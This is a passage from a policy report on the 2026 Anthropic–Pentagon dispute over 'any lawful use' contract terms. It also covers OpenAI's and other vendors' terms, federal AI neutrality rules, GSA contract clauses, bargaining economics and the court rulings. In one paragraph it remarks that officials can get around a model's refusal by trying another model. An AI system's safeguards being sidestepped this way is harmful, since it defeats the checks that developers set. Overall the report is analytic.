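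Models can also change people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Those people were more likely to take that side in their posts, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved in the same direction.

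The effect can persist after the help stops. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had volunteers make classifications in a simulated medical task. Some received recommendations, supposedly from an AI system, that contained a systematic error. When those volunteers later did the task unaided, they kept making the same error. This is the closest evidence that office staff can keep reproducing a model's judgements after they stop using it.

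Neither study closely matches government work. The experiments didn't follow people for months, and the researchers had chosen a bias strong enough to detect. An experienced caseworker has training, colleagues and a supervisor to correct a mistaken habit. But she may use the same assistant every day for a year, far more exposure than any of the volunteers had. The experiments show that this kind of influence is possible, but its size among officials is unknown.

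Having several models on one site could weaken the influence of each. The official who spoke to Tucker liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for writing, and someone who switches between models is less likely to absorb the slant of any one. Switching also makes refusals easier to avoid, because if one model refuses a request, an officer can try another.

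## Who writes the terms of use?

Security approvals did not keep Claude at the Pentagon after Anthropic refused a term allowing any lawful use. Other developers accepted such a term, though at least one added its own conditions. Civilian agencies work under different rules, which deal more with how a model answers than with how officials may use it.

### The Pentagon's any-lawful-use term

In a memorandum on AI strategy signed on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a term lets the military use a model to plan a lawful cyberattack, for example, even if the developer's policy forbids planning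 cyberattacks.

The same memorandum loosened accreditation. It listed ATOs among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate, and it created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also called for new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. A developer could expect fewer security delays but a stricter contract. If officials carry out both orders, contract terms will probably affect which models the Pentagon uses more than accreditation will.

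Hegseth also barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, but he did not define what counts as such tuning. He gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. A refusal trained into a model might not violate an any-lawful-use term, but it could lower the model's score on a benchmark, depending on what the office decided to test.

The main argument for the term is about who should answer for military decisions. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that the military's rules and policies cannot be in the hands of a single company. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss a company's board. A second, practical argument is that a military using five models under five usage policies would have to check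 which model it could use for each job, and a developer might tighten its policy in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic answered that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. US agencies can often buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. When people had to read those records, an agency could follow only a limited number of targets. A language model could help combine the records into profiles of millions of Americans, and much of that might be lawful. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite without asking Congress.

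The usual remedy for an outdated law is for Congress to change it, which supports the Pentagon's side. But a company that refuses to sell its product for one purpose is not governing the military, because the military can buy from someone else. That argument was weak in February 2026, because Claude was then the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Lock-in can give a developer more bargaining power, but it also makes the government's complaint about private control more reasonable.

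### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February. It announced three red lines: no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. But the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", so the red lines can hold only if the law already forbids those uses, or if some other term or technical barrier prevents them.

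OpenAI published what it called the relevant language from the contract, but not the full text. On 2 March it added two terms on surveillance. The table compares the main provisions with existing law.

| Subject | What OpenAI published | What it adds to existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Little, because it applies only where a rule already requires human control |
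| Testing | AI in autonomous weapons must undergo the testing in a directive dated 25 January 2023 | Possibly a lasting duty, if the date fixes the 2023 version |
| High-stakes decisions | The model will not take over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | Little, for the same reason |
| Private information | Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment and other listed authorities | Almost nothing |
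| Domestic law enforcement | No use except as the law permits | Almost nothing |
| Surveillance of Americans (2 March) | No deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal data | Probably a real limit, since agencies can often buy such data lawfully |
| Intelligence agencies (2 March) | The Pentagon affirmed that agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement | A real limit on who uses the model, but OpenAI quoted no contract wording for it |

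The surveillance amendment is the strongest of the published restrictions, but it has gaps. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could read as allowing any lawful surveillance. It also covers only intentional or deliberate monitoring. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the map included several hundred Americans, the Pentagon could argue that it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

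According to OpenAI, the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the models for it. If so, officials may have felt that they were giving up nothing by accepting the amendment. But an any-lawful-use term initially leaves the government to decide whether a particular project counts as mass surveillance, and on a classified network, few people outside the government would know that the question had come up.

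OpenAI also argued that later changes in the law would not weaken its contract, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today. The published wording supports this for the testing directive, which it cites by date. Elsewhere it uses general phrases such as "applicable law" and "Department policy", which a court could take to mean the rules in force when the Pentagon uses the model. On that reading, the Pentagon could remove part of the contractual limit by dropping a requirement for human control from its own policy.

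OpenAI's technical conditions may restrict the Pentagon more than the published contract language does. The company supplies its models only through the cloud, not on edge devices (computers in the field, such as one inside a drone). This makes the models hard to use in autonomous weapons that may lose their connection. It would not prevent a model from recommending targets to officers who approve them after a few seconds, or from directing a system that stays connected.

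OpenAI's classifiers and security-cleared staff should give it a better chance of noticing a forbidden use than Anthropic had. But the company says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, which might block a lawful request. The Pentagon could then object that it had paid for all lawful uses, and the published excerpts do not show whether that objection or OpenAI's discretion would prevail. OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke the contract, but Anthropic had that remedy too.

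### Google, xAI and the May agreements

Less is public about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings on request, whereas OpenAI promised to control its own safety software, so two companies can both sell for lawful use and keep very different amounts of influence. For xAI, the best public evidence is the Pentagon's announcement of an agreement with SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026.

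That announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers the deals of 1 May with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The companies are to put their products on IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". The Pentagon did not mention any limits that the companies had kept. The first release named seven companies, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported Oracle's addition a few hours later. In its press release, Oracle (2026) described its deal as "for lawful use".

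The similar wording suggests that the Pentagon got the same basic permission from all eight, but their contracts may still differ. OpenAI's February contract combined a broad permission with other conditions, and the Pentagon had little reason to advertise such conditions just after excluding a supplier that insisted on its own. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's February terms govern its May agreement. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but neither side has said which others received them.

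During the February dispute, the commentator thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called "all lawful use" highly unusual language. Within about two months, eight Pentagon suppliers had accepted something close to it. A developer that now asks for a new limit will compete with companies that have already agreed to sell with no limits, or at least fewer. When it announced these suppliers, the Pentagon also promised to build its systems to prevent "AI vendor lock", which would make such a developer easier to replace.

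### Civilian rules on how a model answers

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, lets agencies buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

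DEI is the only ideology the order names, and its description of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an official asked a model why a benefits programme reached fewer Black applicants, reviewers might disagree about whether the answer was good social science or dogma. The neutrality principle's ban on encoded judgements covers only intentional ones, so the principle is a poor fit for unintended slants. Gemma's tendency to play down women's care needs would more naturally count as a failure of truth-seeking, if anyone noticed it.

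The order does not require a model to be free of values. It directed the White House budget office to let vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as a model's specifications, evaluations or system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its answers). Anthropic's published constitution for Claude contains many ethical judgements, but publishing it might help the company comply, because officials can read them.

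Budget director Russell Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into specific duties on 11 December. Every new solicitation or order for a language model must include terms on the two principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

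Before buying a model, an agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to send feedback, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. It may also ask how filters restrict the model's answers, whether any training took place abroad, and how the model responds to pairs of political prompts. Similar pairs that differ in a person's gender could reveal a bias like Gemma's.

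The budget office set no minimum score for models. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is largely fair, since vendors write most of the documents that agencies receive. Still, agencies must now collect information about a model's values that FedRAMP's priority lane for AI never required. A careful official could use it to decide what to test.

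The guidance encourages agencies to apply it to national security systems but does not require them to. It covers the Pentagon's ordinary office systems. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's contracting policy office sent purchasing officials instructions on truth-seeking and neutrality in October 2026. The Pentagon therefore has a rule about how models answer as well as one about what it may do with them.

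### GSA's contract clause

GSA came close to adopting an any-lawful-use term for civilian agencies. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system could not have refused work on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". But the vendor would not have had to retrain the model or change its weights, the numbers set during training.

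Under that draft, an agency could have overridden the usage policy written into a contract and probably demanded that the vendor switch off a safeguard that enforced it. The developer could still have influenced the agency's work in the ways officials are least likely to notice, through refusals trained into the model and any slant in its summaries.

GSA softened its proposed clause in June, limiting the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revised draft kept the neutrality requirements but dropped the reference to DEI. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles".

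GSA issued the clause in late September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come, so the wording could change again.

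Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively and indicates uncertainty. They have seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. If the government ends a contract because of the vendor's failings, the vendor is liable for the cost of removing the model, up to 25% of the affected order. GSA removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", but the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

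Tillipman, the procurement scholar, greeted the removal of most of the neutrality language with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) also quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, thought an agency could still try to coerce a vendor but would have less room to do so than under the earlier drafts.

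The power to suspend a model is probably the part most open to political use. In June, GSA proposed allowing suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. The final clause has no such condition, so an official who disliked how a model described an election could stop using it without first proving that the answer was wrong. But agencies could usually stop using a chatbot anyway, so the new right may matter mostly as a warning to developers who want to keep their government customers.

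The clause also takes precedence over any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. This does not necessarily void every usage policy. For instance, a ban on using a model for surveillance would not obviously conflict with a duty to give accurate answers. This precedence would matter more if an agency's contract described work that the developer's policy forbids.

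### Terms that pass through a host

When an agency gets a model through a host, it usually signs a contract with the host, and the host has a separate contract with the developer. The developer's usage policy binds the agency only if the host includes it in the agency's contract. If the host leaves it out and an official uses the model for something the developer prohibits, the developer may have a claim against the host but none against the agency.

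Hegseth's order covers these arrangements because it applies to any contract "through which AI services are procured". Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the eight companies in the May announcement, supply other companies' models as well as their own services. If one of them promised the Pentagon any lawful use of a model whose developer forbids mass surveillance, it would be promising broader rights than the developer had given it. To avoid that, it could ask the developer for broader rights or leave the model out of the contract.

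A host with several models can drop one more easily than it can give up the Pentagon as a customer. It therefore has a reason to press developers to accept the government's terms, even if the government never negotiates with them directly. A developer has more say if the host has no good substitute for its model, which may have been Palantir's situation when it first put Claude on classified networks.

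Hosts and resellers can also be held responsible for things they don't control. *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis of the March draft by the law firm Baker Botts, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for its AI developer's compliance with the whole clause, even though its only agreement with the developer was a standard online contract it could not negotiate.

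The final clause only partly solves this problem. According to Wiley's alert, a supplier counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. When Amazon runs another company's model on its own machines, the developer may never handle the data, so it may have only slight duties under the clause. Nvidia had asked for something like this, arguing in its comments that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". But Amazon would then have promised reasonable efforts to train a model that another company had already trained. It could choose a different model or write better standing instructions, but it could not correct the training.

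Vought's guidance also acknowledges that what agencies can learn from an intermediary, and what the intermediary can fix, depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. An intermediary can also change a model's answers by adding filters and instructions or by training the model further. The guidance lets agencies request details of these changes but doesn't require them to. An agency that asked only for the minimum could receive the developer's account of the model and never learn what the intermediary had changed.

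## Does being hard to replace let a developer keep its limits?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's any-lawful-use term in February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified networks, and officials admitted that they needed it. Anthropic had about as strong a bargaining position as a developer could have, but it still lost its place. Economists have long studied how customers bargain with suppliers they depend on, and their models help explain why the military's dependence gave Anthropic time but not the terms it wanted.

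### What each side loses if talks fail

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) showed how the outcome of a negotiation can depend on what each side would have without a deal. Suppose a model is worth 100 units to an agency and costs the developer 40 to supply, so a deal creates 60 in value. If neither side has an alternative, Nash's solution splits the 60 equally, at a price of 70. Now suppose the agency could get a net benefit of 30 from a rival, so it would lose less if the talks failed. A deal with the first developer then adds only 30 to what the agency could get elsewhere. The two sides split that 30, which leaves the agency with 45 and lowers the price to 55.

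A developer can use the same bargaining power to keep a safety limit instead of charging a higher price. The agency will accept the limit if losing the model would be worse.

Oliver Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) describes how a customer with several suppliers to choose from can lose those alternatives after it signs a contract. Once it has trained its staff and built its software around one supplier, the others are no longer close substitutes. That supplier can then demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

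Contracts cannot prevent all hold-up, because they cannot cover every future situation. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, argued that power then depends on who can deny the other side the use of something it needs. Anthropic could not take back a copy of Claude that the Pentagon was already running, but it could refuse to supply the next version. Since models improve quickly, most of its power probably came from its ability to withhold future versions.

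A customer can also put pressure on a supplier. A developer that wants government work has to spend money on things that are worth little to anyone else. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the D.C. Circuit, mentions Top Secret clearances for the company's staff and premises, and Claude Gov models trained to handle classified material, neither of which would be useful to a bank. Once the developer has spent the money, the government can ask for new terms, knowing that the developer will lose much of its investment if it gives up the work.

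Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon had known about its limits for more than a year, and had accepted them, before objecting to them. On this account, it was the government that reopened the terms after Anthropic had invested. The Pentagon could reply that it was negotiating a new use of Claude and had never promised to keep the old terms.

### An example with a safety limit

Suppose a government expects to use a model for another 24 months, and it loses 4 units of value a month because a safety limit prevents some work or forces it to do that work another way. If it accepts the limit, it loses 96 units in total. If it refuses and the developer withdraws the model, it loses 10 units a month until officials approve a substitute without the limit.

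If accreditation takes 18 months, refusing the limit costs 180 units, so the government accepts it. If accreditation takes three months, refusing costs 30 units, so the government switches. The two choices cost the same, 96 units, at 9.6 months. In this version of the example, whether the limit stays in place depends on how long accreditation takes.

The result changes if the developer keeps serving the government until the substitute is ready. The government then loses 4 units a month to the limit while it waits, but it is never without a model.

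| Wait for an approved substitute | Cost of switching if the developer withdraws at once | Cost of switching if the developer serves until then | Cost of accepting the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 12 | 96 |
| 9.6 months | 96 | 38.4 | 96 |
| 18 months | 180 | 72 | 96 |
| 24 months | 240 | 96 | 96 |

With a phase-out like this, the government switches even if approval takes 18 months, so slow accreditation alone no longer protects the limit, though other switching costs might. If rebuilding software and retraining staff cost another 30 units, switching after 18 months would cost 102, and the government would accept the limit.

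The developer's decision also depends on what it would lose either way. Suppose it would lose 50 units by dropping the limit, because some staff would resign and some customers would stop trusting it, but only 20 by giving up the contract. It would then keep the limit. But if the government adds a penalty of 40, the developer would lose 60 by refusing, and if it cared only about this total, it would give in. A government can therefore get its way by penalizing refusal, even if it cannot find a substitute any sooner.

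### How the dispute began

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon started over GenAI.mil, a website planned for unclassified work, where the Pentagon could do without Claude. In September 2025, while the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on the site, the Pentagon insisted for the first time on the right to all lawful uses. GenAI.mil opened with Gemini in December. By late February, Anthropic was the only company among its peers that had not supplied its technology to the new network, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS.

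Claude was much harder to replace on the classified networks, but the Pentagon wanted the same terms there. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that officials were demanding that four developers allow use for "all lawful purposes" in both classified and unclassified work. The dispute therefore spread from a product the Pentagon could do without to one it relied on.

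Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei's reasons for keeping the two restrictions were partly technical. He said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that using it for surveillance could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. On 15 January he wrote that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

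A technical objection leaves room for compromise, because the developer could lift the limit once the model improved. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits it considered essential would contradict its "deeply held values", and a better model would not remove that objection.

One apparent concession made matters worse. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Exceptions should make a limit less restrictive, but Michael took the offer as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations, and he later gave this as one reason to treat Anthropic as a security risk. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, an officer in the middle of an operation could hardly wait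 for a supplier to approve an exception, so it is easy to see why the offer did not appeal to the Pentagon.

### Why the Pentagon would not accept two narrow limits

Anthropic says Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed a military operation. If there was no such case, the limits placed little burden on the Pentagon from month to month, and the example above suggests that it should have accepted them.

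Officials gave Axios a practical reason for refusing. They said it was often unclear what would count as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with Anthropic or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. On this view, a limit causes problems even if it never stops an operation, because commanders have to plan for the chance that it will.

The Pentagon was also negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* noted that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would set the tone for those talks. If the Pentagon had let Anthropic keep two limits, the other three developers could have asked for limits of their own. A limit that causes 4 units of trouble a month in one contract could cause 16 in four contracts, and more if each developer chose a different limit. This is probably a large part of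 why the Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's limits, even though they had caused it little trouble and it depended heavily on Claude.

Officials openly acknowledged their dependence. One told Axios that Anthropic's rivals were "just behind" in specialised government applications, and that the Pentagon would need an "orderly replacement" if it dropped the company. Another said that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" and that Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand like this". This official wanted to punish a supplier that was hard to leave, whereas in the simple model the customer makes concessions to it.

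### The ultimatum of 24 February

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and brought his deputy, two under secretaries, his chief spokesman and the Pentagon's top lawyer, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Few companies with a contract worth at most $200 million would get such a meeting. An official told Axios before the meeting that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

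Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. This was true for unclassified work but not yet for classified work. xAI had recently signed a contract to bring Grok onto classified systems, and the Pentagon was speeding up similar talks with OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic's bargaining power was shrinking while the two sides talked. Dependence on one supplier gives a customer a strong reason to approve others, and the Pentagon controlled much of the approval process.

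Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would either exclude the company as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. That law lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first. The threats make more sense as bargaining moves than as assessments of the danger Anthropic posed, because exclusion would have increased Anthropic's loss from a failed deal, while compulsion would have reduced the Pentagon's by letting it keep Claude.

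Pentagon officials said they planned to keep using Anthropic's tools whatever the company wanted, according to Michigan Public (2026). They could keep running the copies they already had without compelling the company to do anything. But a senior official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. A defence consultant suggested that the company could fight an order to do this by arguing that the Act covers commercially available products, not software already tailored to sensitive government work. Even if the Pentagon had won in court, it would have needed Anthropic's engineers to train the new model, and it would have struggled to tell whether they were doing their best.

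Exclusion was the more serious threat because a supply-chain-risk designation could also drive away companies that worked for the Pentagon. The contract itself would have brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which Axios put at $14 billion, even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million over two years. Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the most the contract could have paid in a year.

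Many of those companies could replace Claude more easily than the Pentagon could. Lockheed Martin, a large weapons manufacturer, said it would follow the government's direction and expected "minimal impacts" because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The Pentagon could therefore offset its own dependence on Claude by pressuring customers that did not depend on Claude. A developer that is hard to replace in one market may be easy to replace in the markets where it earns most of its money.

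### The refusal and the phase-out

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's request on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to it. He said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it was free to choose another contractor.

Anthropic also stood to lose by giving way. It had built its reputation on safety, and it says it has never offered a model to any customer without a usage policy. Axios reported unease among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon, so some might have left if the company had dropped the limits. Anthropic could also challenge the penalties in court, and it could survive losing the contract because it earned nearly all its revenue elsewhere. A start-up that sold mainly to the military would have found it much harder to refuse, even if its product had been just as difficult to replace.

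The public response offset some of the damage. Anthropic said more than a million people signed up for Claude each day in the week after the ban, according to O'Brien and Toropin. The company could not have counted on this when it refused, and most of the new users were probably not paying.

The ban of 27 February combined the two threats. Hegseth excluded Anthropic from military work but required it to keep serving the Pentagon during the six-month phase-out, and President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. As in the example, the phase-out spared the Pentagon most of the disruption of being without a model, although the Pentagon still had to rebuild its software.

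Anthropic had offered to help with such a transition before the ban, so it never threatened to withdraw suddenly. Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat operations. Threatening to withdraw would also have supported Hegseth's accusation that the company wanted a veto over the military. A developer that presents itself as responsible may therefore be unable to use its strongest threat, withdrawal, when its customer depends on it most.

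### Talks after the designation

Negotiations continued after the ban. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft. He wrote "I think we are very close here" and said he hoped it would work because he was running out of time. Anthropic received notice of the designation later that day. On 5 March Amodei said the two sides had recently had "productive conversations" about whether the Pentagon could keep using Claude and, if not, how to arrange a smooth transition.

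The email is the best evidence that being hard to replace might still have won Anthropic something. Michael had already written a memorandum calling the company hostile, yet he was trying to reach a deal with it. It is unclear which side had moved. If the Pentagon had agreed to some version of the two limits, its dependence on Claude had nearly preserved them, but if Anthropic had softened them, the penalties were working. Lin thought the government might have been willing to make a quiet deal after punishing the company publicly, which fits either possibility.

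### Dependence, politics or the refusal itself

Being hard to replace seems to have given Anthropic time and attention. The talks lasted about five months before the ultimatum, the defence secretary took part in person, and the Pentagon kept using Claude for months after the ban. The limits also survived before September 2025, but that is much weaker evidence of bargaining power because the Pentagon had not yet asked Anthropic to remove them.

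Expectations about how long it would take to replace Claude probably mattered as much as how dependent the government was on it at the time. In February, people familiar with the work forecast that replacing Claude could take up to 18 months, but Hegseth set a six-month limit. If he had believed the longest forecasts, he would have had more reason to compromise. He may have underestimated the work and been lucky that it went quickly, or he may have known that officials could shorten the approvals for new suppliers.

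Some supporters of the government think dependence on Claude made a clash more likely. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. By this reasoning, the more the Pentagon relied on Claude, the less it could tolerate any limit on how it used the model. When Hegseth announced the ban, he similarly said that American troops would never be "held hostage" by technology companies.

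That argument helps explain the urgency and anger of February 2026, but not the original demand. The Pentagon asked OpenAI, Google and xAI for the same terms, although it was not yet using any of their models on its classified networks. If it had had a good substitute for Claude, it would probably still have asked Anthropic, but it might then simply have let the contract lapse.

Others blame politics or Anthropic's public stance. A source told Axios that senior defence officials had been frustrated with the company for some time and welcomed the chance to pick a public fight. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Lin held that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until after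 the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit instead attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal.

The two explanations may account for different parts of what happened. A refusal is enough to explain why a customer would look for another supplier, but not why the president banned Anthropic from civilian agencies that had no part in the argument, or why Hegseth told military contractors to end all their business with the company. Politics and publicity better explain those measures, and probably also made a private settlement harder, since neither side could give way without appearing to have lost.

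OpenAI announced its own red lines on surveillance and weapons within hours of the ban and still got a deal, which seems to support the political explanation. But it also accepted the broad permission that Anthropic had rejected. A better test would be a company that was on good terms with the administration and refused to grant that permission as firmly as Anthropic did, but no such case is known.

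### The government's interest in Mythos

On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that uses its new Mythos model to defend software against cyberattacks. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei discussed possible cooperation with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by Lin, the White House budget office was preparing procedures for agencies to use the model.

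Mythos was new, so no agency was locked in to it. Officials wanted it for what it could do, even though the president had told them to stop using Anthropic's products. The episode is good evidence that a capable model can give its developer influence even when customers face no switching costs. Price may have added to the model's appeal, since Anthropic committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers.

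A model's capability can also protect its developer's safety limit, even when a government can accredit a substitute quickly. In the earlier example, a government that could get a substitute in three months chose to switch, losing 30 units. Suppose the substitute is also worse by 4 units a month for the remaining 21 months. That adds 84 units, for a total loss of 114, so the government would do better to accept the limit and lose 96. This protection lasts only until a rival catches up. Vincent reported that by September, Michael was saying Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models.

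However, using Mythos to find and repair software flaws did not test Anthropic's two limits, because this work involves neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons. An agency could use the model for it without accepting anything the agency had objected to. A request to use Mythos for work that the limits forbid would test them.

*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that some of the National Security Agency could no longer use the model. The agency is part of the Pentagon, where the designation still applied. The same month, Nextgov reported that Anthropic had suspended its top models after a US export control order, so the dispute may not have been the only cause. In either case, a strong need for better cyber defence did not guarantee the agency continued access.

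By September, members of the administration were contradicting each other in public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic". A day later, Michael replied that the Pentagon still considered the company a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The bargaining models treat the customer as a single party with one set of interests, but US government departments wanted different things from Anthropic. A developer can use a new AI model to win back some departments while the one that rejected its limits continues to reject them.

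## What may a government do to a supplier that refuses its terms?

The Pentagon excluded Claude in March 2026 despite its security approvals. Besides withdrawing its own business, a government can reduce a developer's sales to other customers, because many of them also sell to the government. Anthropic estimated that the measures against it would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%. A developer deciding whether to keep a safety limit therefore needs to know which of these measures are lawful. Two courts considered the question under different statutes in August and September 2026, and one ruled for Anthropic while the other ruled for the Pentagon.

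### Three ways to cut off a supplier

The mildest response to a refusal is to buy from someone else. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon could do this. The main constitutional limit is that an agency generally may not end a contract to punish the contractor for speaking about a public issue, although courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the agency's needs as a customer. At a hearing, the government's lawyer would not say yes or no when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

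A government can also exclude a supplier from certain systems, which affects contractors as well. If the Pentagon only stopped buying Claude, a contractor could still put Claude inside an intelligence program it was building for the Pentagon. An exclusion prevents that, but the contractor can keep using Claude in its civilian business.

The harshest measure is to bar contractors from dealing with the supplier at all. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced such a ban on 27 February, saying that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". A manufacturer of fighter jets could not have used Claude even to answer questions about its airliners. Judge Rita Lin called the ban a secondary boycott, meaning pressure on a company through the companies it trades with.

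The government's lawyers conceded to Lin that no statute authorised the boycott, but they had refused to agree to an injunction against it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom in choosing contractors, so it could enforce the boycott quietly by giving no new work to companies that ignored it. Several law firms had suggested that contractors should perhaps reconsider their relationship with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns.

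A narrower exclusion can have some of the same effect. After the Pentagon won in September, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that none of its military work depends on it.

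### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

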